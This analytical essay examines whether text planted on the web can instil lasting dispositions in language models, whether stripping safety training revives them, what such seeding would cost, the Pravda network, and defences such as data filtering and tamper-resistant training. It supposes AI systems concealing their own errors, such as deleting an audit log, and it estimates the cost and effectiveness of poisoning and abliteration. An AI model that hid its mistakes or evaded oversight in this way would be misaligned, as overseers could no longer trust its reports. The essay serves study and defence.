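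A model's account of its motives is also a poor guide to its behavior. The charter-trained copy given 164 contradictory examples retained knowledge of the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as the copy that followed them. But it had stopped acting on them, particularly when following them had greater downsides. Someone who removed a model's safety training and then questioned it about its values could therefore detect planted text that no longer had much influence on its behavior.

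The documents also had a limited effect on behaviour that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. The charter has seven clauses, and in another experiment the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. With charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without them. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher applying those two clauses. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four of its rules made models less likely to follow four others they had learned only from documents.

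Other developers report more lasting effects. Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in which documents about the intended principles of the company's model improved its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but post-training in that work taught the same character that the documents described. Someone who plants text on the web can't count on post-training to reinforce it, and a developer is likely to train against anything harmful it notices.

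Reinforcement learning may be a particular obstacle. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study by Tice and colleagues, regards long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks as perhaps the most important source of misalignment, so it now aims to produce base models whose alignment priors last through the rest of training. When Baines and colleagues taught the dispatching task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 under supervised fine-tuning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

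## What cheap removal is worth to someone planting text

Suppose someone publishes text meant to make future AI systems conceal their mistakes, and a base model learns from it. When the model plays an AI system that looks after a company's servers, it is now 20 percentage points more likely to delete the log entry recording its own error. Call this the full effect. How much of it reaches the models people actually use depends on three quantities:

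- f, the share of all use that runs on stripped or further fine-tuned models
- m, the share of the full effect left after the developer's post-training
- r, the share left after someone has stripped or fine-tuned the released model.

Averaged over all use, the planted text then has an effect of

full effect × [(1 − f)m + fr] = full effect × [m + f(r − m)].

If nobody altered released models, the average would be m times the full effect. Alteration therefore adds f(r − m) times the full effect, which is positive only if r exceeds m. Making safety training cheaper to remove can raise f, because more people will remove it, but it doesn't directly affect r or m.

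The table uses the full effect of 20 points and assumes that f is 5 per cent. All the values are illustrative.

| Assumption | m | r | Average effect without alteration | Average effect with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 0.25 | 1 | 5.00 points | 5.75 points | +0.75 |
| No return | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.00 points | 5.00 points | 0 |
| Fading | 0.25 | 0.10 | 5.00 points | 4.85 points | −0.15 |
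| Full return of a nearly hidden effect | 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 points | 1.19 points | +0.99 |

With m at 0.25, even a full return raises the average effect by only 15 per cent. In the last row it rises about sixfold, because post-training had hidden almost everything and the altered copies supply most of what remains. Every figure is also conditional on the text having entered the corpus and taught the model something. If the chance of that is one in ten, all the expected effects are a tenth as large.

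The experiment by Tice and colleagues allows a rough estimate of m. Misaligned documents added in the extra stage at the end raised the misalignment rate on matched scenarios, compared with the unfiltered model, by 28.8 points before post-training and 6.5 points after it, so m was about 0.23. For aligned documents added at the same stage, m was about 0.61. The model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which makes m negative, but this may be chance because it comes from a single training run. Their later test of harmless fine-tuning found no return towards the base model, so r is close to m.

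### Who gains from removal

Someone who controls a model's weights has little use for planted text. The same kind of fine-tuning that removes refusals for a few dollars can also teach the model the behaviour they want, and they can test the result the same day and try again if it fails. They can then upload the altered model for others to download. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, they have even less reason to plant text.

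Someone who publishes text and relies on strangers to strip the models has no such control. The strangers choose the model, the method and any training data, and r may differ between methods. The most common method on Hugging Face now seems to be abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, cites research by the counterterrorism centre NCITE that found abliterated models on the site outnumber those stripped in other ways.

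This matters because the theories of reversion concern what further training does to a model, and abliteration need not involve any. It could still release a planted disposition if the model had been holding that disposition back through the same direction that triggers refusal, but nobody has tested this. Otherwise r should stay close to m. Suppose that, of the 5 per cent of use in the table, 3 per cent ran on edited models with no return and 2 per cent on retrained models with a full return. The gain would then be

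0.02 × (1 − 0.25) × 20 = 0.30 points,

compared with 0.75 in the table.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and praise a user's plan to build a bomb. This is an anecdote, but those models apparently kept an assistant's eager manner when they lost their refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, and told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Neither description suggests that an older character has returned.

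The same formula applies to someone who publishes stories about honest AI systems hoping to improve later models, except that the full effect is now a reduction in misconduct. Harmful fine-tuning made the models built by Tice and colleagues misaligned regardless of what pretraining had taught them, so r may be close to zero for copies stripped that way. The person publishing the stories loses up to fm of the full effect and would prefer removal to be expensive.

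A backdoor needs no removal at all. The planted command that Hu and colleagues studied worked in the finished agent, which is the version most people would run. Later fine-tuning is more likely to damage a backdoor than to help it, and in one experiment harmless training cut a backdoor's success rate by more than half. If a planted backdoor kept 45 per cent of its strength in altered copies and all of it elsewhere, and f were again 5 per cent, the change would be

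0.05 × (0.45 − 1) ≈ −0.03,

or a loss of about 3 per cent. Cheap removal can therefore help only the person who relies on strangers, and only if what they planted is something post-training hides and stripping restores.

### What the text would cost

Writing the text is the cheap part. Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens in all, and estimated that text of similar quality would cost $4,000 to $8,000. To match the share of about 1 per cent in their main experiment, someone would need 59 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which at the same rate would cost between

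59/11 × $4,000 ≈ $21,000 and 59/11 × $8,000 ≈ $43,000.

FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text that many researchers train on, has more than 15 trillion English tokens. One per cent of that would cost roughly $55,000 to $109,000.

But most of what a person publishes won't reach the model. The filters for Olmo 3 kept about 15 per cent of the web documents they examined. If planted pages survived at that rate, someone would have to publish about 385 billion tokens to get 59 billion through, which would cost $140,000 to $280,000. Fluent articles might survive at a higher rate than the average web page, but any pages that crawlers missed would lower the rate. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the websites.

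Those sums are small for a government, but the volume of text is enormous. The 59 billion tokens come to about 80 million documents of the average length that Tice and colleagues used. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for articles from state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, such as the BBC and Russia's RT. These articles made up 0.19 to 0.6 per cent of English pages, depending on the year. Someone aiming for 1 per cent of the English web would therefore have to supply more pages than all these outlets combined.

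Someone planting text can't rely on repeating it, because developers differ in how they remove duplicates. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles across all languages, but removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl of the web, so an article that stayed online could enter the collection many times, while another developer might keep only one copy.

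Some developers also filter out particular publishers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers screened the training data for Russian state propaganda, with special attention to Russian-language pages. One reason it gives is that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so ordinary Russian web text is already one-sided on some subjects.

Other losses are accidental. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, checked whether text from several influence operations had reached Common Crawl (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). It found many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, but the ones it examined were empty. This was because the pages load their articles with a script that runs in a reader's browser, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run.

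A developer faces none of these losses and can add the text at the end of training, when less of it is needed. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens at that stage, which would cost about $180 to $360 at the rate they give.

Someone posting on the web also has to wait until a developer has released a model and somebody has removed its safety training. Until then, they learn almost nothing about whether the text is working. Few large base models are public, so DFRLab had to use a Meta base model whose training data ended in December 2023. As a result, in April 2026 DFRLab could not yet check whether models had memorised most of the material it was worried about.

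Targeting is a weakness for someone planting text on the English web, but may be less of one in other languages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. In English, many independent outlets have begun to block crawlers, and the share of state media pages that come from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. A planter's share of the text on a narrow subject can grow simply because other publishers have withdrawn. This is unlikely to work well for text about how an AI system behaves, because every widely used language has a great deal of text about AI.

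### How much use runs on stripped models

Nobody has measured f. Casper and colleagues explain that researchers find it hard to track how people use open-weight models, because that use is spread over many computers and no company oversees it. Counts of stripped models give some idea of the supply:

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | 2024 | abliterated models on Hugging Face | about 600 |
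| Michigan Public | May 2026 | the same | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | models with "abliterated" in their listing | 8,159 |

The last figure comes from Guézennec (2026), *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, a French web developer's guide to running such models at home. The counts use different search terms, which may explain part of the apparent growth between May and September. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large for this difference to explain.

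The number of models doesn't measure how many people use them. In June 2026, a listing on Hugging Face showed 437,000 downloads for an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4, 61,900 for a stripped Qwen model and about 5,000 for another Gemma version. For comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. One download may serve thousands of people or nobody, so the ratio between these figures isn't an estimate of f. The figures do suggest that a few stripped models account for much of the demand and that the most popular have a substantial audience.

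Stripping has also become a business. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes Abliteration.ai, a subscription service that launched in September. The company's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to customers such as security testers and government contractors. These customers don't need suitable hardware or knowledge of how to alter a model. People who prefer to strip a model themselves can use Heretic, with two lines of instructions and in as little as a few minutes.

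Hosting platforms could reduce the supply of stripped models. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. Others remained available, including another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same creator. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems, but a model that doesn't refuse requests may have other purposes, and the company did not explain how it distinguishes between them.

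Even so, f is probably small. Suppose open-weight models handle a fifth of all use, and one in twenty of those uses runs on a stripped model. Then

f = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

With full return and m at 0.25, the gain from stripping falls from 0.75 points to 0.15, though both inputs are guesses. Open-weight models are much more prominent on some platforms, such as the marketplace OpenRouter, but OpenRouter's customers choose among many developers' models, which most ChatGPT or Gemini users never do.

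Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary work would raise f, perhaps by a lot. They would not necessarily make planting text more valuable, because Tice and colleagues found that this kind of harmless training did not bring back what pretraining taught.

An average over all use could also hide a danger concentrated in a few uses. Stripped models appeal to people who want help with work that other models refuse, and a hidden tendency could do more harm there than in many ordinary conversations. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, once its safety restrictions had been removed, complied with every harmful request in another test. But a criminal can get such an attack from any capable stripped model, whether or not someone planted text years earlier. Planted text would matter only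 if the model did something its user didn't request, such as hiding a failure from the security team that relies on it.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of seeding is a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counts roughly 90 sites and more than six million articles since 2014, with a new article every few seconds. Earlier reporting counted about 150 sites. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, also found hundreds of media webpages that link to the network, which could help crawlers find it. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's operators want to shape what language models say. The American Sunlight Project, another research group, named this practice "LLM grooming".

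In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised that study for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using obscure questions meant to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

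Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those used the site to support the claim. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. They attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reputable sources.

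Thirteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but a far larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their research, published in December 2026, which put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. The models agreed with Kremlin narratives in fewer than 10 per cent of answers, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and less often when asked ordinary questions about Ukraine. They sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources much more often.

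Results can be worse on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI, which studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the answers GDI counted. This is compatible with the low overall rates, because GDI chose subjects on which the models were likely to fail. It shows that someone who invents a story nobody else has covered can get models to repeat it, but also that the method works only for such stories.

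The sources that AI search assistants cite also vary by language. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute it more to how the assistants select sources than to a coordinated campaign.

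All these studies tested chatbots that may search the web as they answer, so their results can't separate what a model learned in training from what it had just read. The difference matters here because a developer can block a site from its search results in an afternoon, while a model stripped of its safety training and run on someone's laptop may not search the web at all. If it doesn't, only text that changed its weights could influence it.

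Evidence on training data is thinner. DFRLab found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site invites this by giving crawlers a directory of its pages. Common Crawl's monthly releases each contain roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had appeared in a single release, they would have made up

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.002%

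of it. DFRLab expects such material to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. That finding concerned a gibberish backdoor, so it is weak support for a prediction about opinions on Ukraine.

Getting text into a crawl also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. In 2023, Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one site run by Doppelgänger, an older Russian operation, but when DFRLab gave Meta's base model the openings of Doppelgänger articles, the model couldn't reproduce the rest. It did reproduce an RT article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, almost word for word. A model can learn from text without memorising it, so the test may miss some influence.

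To supply 1 per cent of Olmo 3's corpus, the Pravda network would have to publish about 13 times as many articles as it has so far, and all of them would have to end up in the corpus. But the network aims to influence beliefs about the war, and much less text might be enough for that. Nobody has reported testing whether models stripped of their safety training repeat the network's claims more often than the assistants they came from.

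### Planted text that works without removal

The best evidence that published text can sway language models comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web, where a filter that blocks official sites would miss it.

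The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same events, or ordinary Chinese web text, then gave each version standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted news had the largest. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, which probably made the effect larger.

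Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models portray governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation across 37 countries, but it is consistent with the experiment.

This strengthens the case for planting text but weakens the case that cheap removal matters to it. The slant survived post-training that was in English and had little to do with Chinese politics, and it appears in the assistants that companies release. In the formula, m is already well above zero, so the planter reaches users even if nobody removes the safety training. The Chinese government had also been distributing this text for years for reasons other than influencing language models, at a scale that someone starting now could hardly match.

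### When removal would change the decision

Cheap removal matters most for a disposition that post-training hides almost completely. Developers test their assistants, and if they notice an AI system concealing its mistakes, they can train against it. A planted tendency that stays in the weights for long may therefore be one the released model hardly ever shows. If stripping brought it back in full, even a small f would matter. With m at 0.01 and f at 1 per cent, stripped copies would roughly double the average effect in the opening example, from 0.20 to about 0.40 points. Strangers would do the stripping at no expense to the planter, and the developer could neither observe the behaviour in those copies nor recall them. A single campaign could also reach every developer who draws on the same crawls.

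How well hidden the effect must be follows from the formula. For alteration to make planting at least half as valuable again, f(r − m) has to be at least m/2, which means that

r ≥ m(1 + 1/(2f)).

If f is 5 per cent, r must be at least 11 times m. Assuming that stripping can't make the effect stronger than it was in the base model, m can then be at most about 0.09. If f is 1 per cent, r must be at least 51 times m, and m can be at most about 0.02. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gave a value of 0.23, well above both limits, although a commercial developer's longer post-training might hide more of the effect.

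The case against planting text for this purpose holds without proof that r equals m. Someone with $140,000 to spend on text could instead spend a few dollars fine-tuning a popular open-weight model to learn the behaviour, then publish it as an uncensored version. They would know what they had made, and it might reach as many people as the Gemma model with 437,000 downloads. Planting text is better only if they want to reach models that other people alter, and then the result depends on filters they can't see and training data that strangers choose. They may also get the opposite of the behaviour they wanted, as happened when ordinary post-training followed pretraining with misaligned text throughout.

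This assessment would change if researchers found a planted disposition that was almost absent from a released assistant but reappeared after people removed its safety training by the methods they actually use. An experiment to test this would have to include abliteration as well as fine-tuning, because abliteration is now so common. Researchers could run it on the models that Tice and colleagues have already released, without pretraining new ones.

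## Defences built into pretraining and into released weights

A developer who releases a model's weights has to expect someone to strip its safety training, so lasting protection has to come from what the base model did or didn't learn, or from making the weights harder to alter. Most existing defences deal with dangerous knowledge or refusals, and there is little evidence on how they affect planted dispositions.

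### Removing knowledge before pretraining

If a model never learns a subject, removing its refusals can't expose knowledge of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. The subject was biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

Their filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms. About 92 per cent of web documents pass and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then screens the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the subject. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. For pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the total. In midtraining, one model's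 data was filtered with the word list alone, which removed 9.4 per cent, and another's with both steps, which removed 5 per cent.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of the missing biology, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models this biology by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 parameter updates, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining. By comparison, five updates were enough to remove many of Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a dangerous subject.

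The attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred updates can easily run thousands more. They expect training data to be the main obstacle, because the biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. A person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the danger is smaller than these results suggest.

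Partial filtering may achieve little, because half of a large dataset is evidently enough to learn from. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets.

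Developers can go beyond filtering and train a model during pretraining to predict text on the subject poorly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with updates that made medical text harder for the model to predict. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model protected by filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

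### Why dispositions are harder to filter out

A developer can check whether a filter has removed knowledge by asking the model questions with known answers, then comparing its score with an unfiltered model's score and with the score expected from random guessing. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard biology test, where random guessing scores 25 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

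Dispositions have no such reference points. When Tice and colleagues filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, their base model still chose the misaligned option in 31 per cent of matched scenarios. That figure could reflect text the filter missed, what the model had learned about people, or confusion about the questions. A low rate when the model plays one character is also weak evidence of how it would play another.

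Fine-tuning is a useful test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because a model can't produce precise facts it hasn't learned. But a model can learn to conceal its mistakes without specialist facts, and brief fine-tuning on bad medical advice is enough to make some models misbehave in unrelated areas. So if a model pretrained on filtered data quickly picked up a bad disposition, that wouldn't show the filter had failed.

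In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why filtering has worked for scientific knowledge but not for toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The idea is that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can show a general tendency without that part. They also tested Maini and colleagues' filtered models, which didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The explanation is still speculative, but it fits both sets of results.

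The relevant text is also harder to find. A list of technical terms will catch most papers about pathogens, but examples of people concealing mistakes appear in novels, court reports and office emails, and removing all of these would also remove much of what a model learns about honesty. Filtering only text about AI is more practical, though the keyword list that Tice and colleagues used also caught a lot of neutral technical writing, and someone planting text could avoid the listed words.

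*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes several aims of filtering data for alignment. A developer could reduce the number of stories about misaligned AI, or remove information about how researchers test and monitor AI systems. The second aim targets knowledge, so the developer could check whether the model still had it. A model without that knowledge might still be inclined to deceive, but it would be less able to recognise a test, so its other test results would be more trustworthy.

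### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Instead of removing text, a developer can add documents in which AI systems behave well. Pretraining works the same way regardless of who wrote the text or why, so if stories about an AI system reporting its own errors make honest behaviour more likely, stories about one hiding them could make dishonest behaviour more likely. Both the developer and someone planting harmful text need the model to apply what it reads about AI systems to its own conduct, and need the effect to survive later training. Evidence that the developer's documents have a lasting effect is therefore also some evidence that planting harmful text could work.

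The developer is in a much better position to use this mechanism, because it controls the rest of the training. Even so, aligned text didn't protect the models Tice and colleagues built from harmful fine-tuning. That result doesn't show that such fine-tuning would also erase the effect of planted misaligned text, because both push the model toward misalignment. A fairer comparison would use abliteration, which removes refusals without any harmful examples.

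Adding text can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology documents to contain false information, in subtle and obvious versions, and added these during midtraining. The false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect the documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better. They also think rewriting documents one at a time produced no coherent set of false beliefs. Someone planting text about AI could have the same problem if their documents didn't support one another.

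### Making weights harder to alter

Tamper-resistant training tries to find weights that stay safe after someone fine-tunes them. The best-known method is TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy of the model, measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. In simplified form, training minimises

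λ₁ × L_attack(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is high when the attack has succeeded, L_retain is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

How well the defence worked depended heavily on the choice of L_attack. Training the model to maximise the attacker's prediction errors made them rise sharply at the start of an attack, but they soon fell again. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked throughout the simulated attack.

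The table shows TAR's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Restricted subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
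| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models with other safeguards scored between 61 and 66 per cent on biosecurity, so TAR was a large improvement, but it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR worked less well for refusals. Attack success after fine-tuning averaged 63.9 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model, and the model's rating for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

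Averages can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and the 26th brings it back to 70. The average is

(25 × 25 + 70) / 26 ≈ 26.7%,

which looks like almost complete protection. The length of the attacks matters too. Most of those on TAR lasted 500 updates, a twentieth of the longest that O'Brien and colleagues used.

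Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that takes account of both the timing of a failure and lost ability. They test the model at intervals during an attack and calculate

∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

where t is the number of updates so far. A model that stays safe for 400 updates scores higher than one that fails after 50, and a model that is safe only because it can no longer answer anything scores close to zero. Tests in 2026 have generally found tamper-resistant safeguards weaker than first reported, because fine-tuning still removed them or because the protected models had lost too much ability.

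TAR simulates a new attack for every weight update, so using long attacks takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method called PATCHER that needs less. PATCHER runs one long simulated attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers both at its current weights, θ, and at θ + δ, using the same δ for many updates before simulating another attack.

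On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate after one kind of harmful fine-tuning was 56.0 per cent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 18.2 per cent with PATCHER. The paper's headline reduction of 67.5 per cent comes from this result. With a different harmful dataset, PATCHER lowered the rate on the same test only from 76.1 to 71.4 per cent, a reduction of about 6 per cent. An attacker can choose the dataset, so the smaller reduction is the better guide to how much protection PATCHER offers.

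TAR and PATCHER both simulate fine-tuning, whereas abliteration edits the weights directly, so resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to abliteration. Casper and colleagues also point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only make removal harder and stripped models less common.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Many people who fine-tune a model, or download someone else's fine-tune, don't want to lose its safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November 2026, describes a way to restore it without further training. The method compares the original assistant's activations on different kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with safe answers, then turns this direction into a small adapter that can be added to any fine-tuned version of the same model.

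The tests covered harmful requests, misuse for cyberattacks, excessive refusals and general ability. Fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model had lost an average of 4.2 points across the four measures, and the adapter restored 2.3, about 55 per cent. On harmful requests, the models had lost 4.9 points and the adapter added 8.5, making them more cautious than the original assistant. The adapter hardly changed general ability, which had fallen the most.

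For a small Qwen model, the adapter recovered about 36 per cent of the average loss. The fine-tuned versions of this model mainly refused too often, and making a model more cautious can worsen that. A company should therefore check what its fine-tuned model has lost before applying the adapter.

The adapter helps a careful deployer, such as a company that builds a service on a model from Hugging Face without knowing exactly how it was trained. It doesn't stop someone who wants a model stripped of its safety training, because that person can leave the adapter off. The developers don't claim that it withstands deliberate attacks, and they warn that publishing a safety direction could help people who want to suppress it. The adapter also targets answers to requests. If the fine-tuned model had begun to conceal its own mistakes, the adapter might restore its refusals without changing that behaviour,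 which would give the company false confidence.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test what others could turn it into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

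The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. The original model hadn't refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

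These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, so a real attacker might do better. They also compared their specially trained model with open-weight models that had no such training, and this comparison understates what the other models could do. They warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing risk, since a series of small increases could eventually make open models very dangerous.

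### What a test for planted dispositions would involve

Wallace and colleagues measured what their altered model could do on request. A test for planted dispositions would have to measure what a model does unasked after its safety training is removed, and it couldn't use the same method. Researchers find the limits of a capability by training the model to improve it, but training a model to conceal its mistakes would only show that it can learn to, which is probably true of any capable model. The test would have to remove refusals without teaching the behaviour being tested.

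A developer could remove the safety training from several copies of its model using the methods people use, including abliteration and training on harmful answers, and confirm that each copy had lost its refusals but kept its abilities. It could then give the copies and the released assistant long tasks with opportunities for misconduct, such as altering a server's audit log. If only the copies trained on harmful answers tampered with the log, those answers would be the most likely cause. If the abliterated copy also tampered with it, and more often than the released assistant, safety training may have been hiding a disposition to misbehave.

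To learn whether planted text was responsible, the developer would need a comparison model trained without it. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, so at an illustrative $2 an hour a second run would cost

2,100,000 × $2 = $4.2 million.

Repeating only midtraining would take much less compute, but would detect only the effects of text added at that stage. Researchers could first try the test on the models that Tice and colleagues released, since the text planted in those models' training data is known.

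Rare behaviour requires many trials. If a stripped model tampers with its log once in every thousand tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in 3,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Comparing copies takes similar effort. The developer would need about 2,300 tasks for each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Long tasks are expensive to run, and someone has to check whether each apparent case of concealment was deliberate or an oversight.

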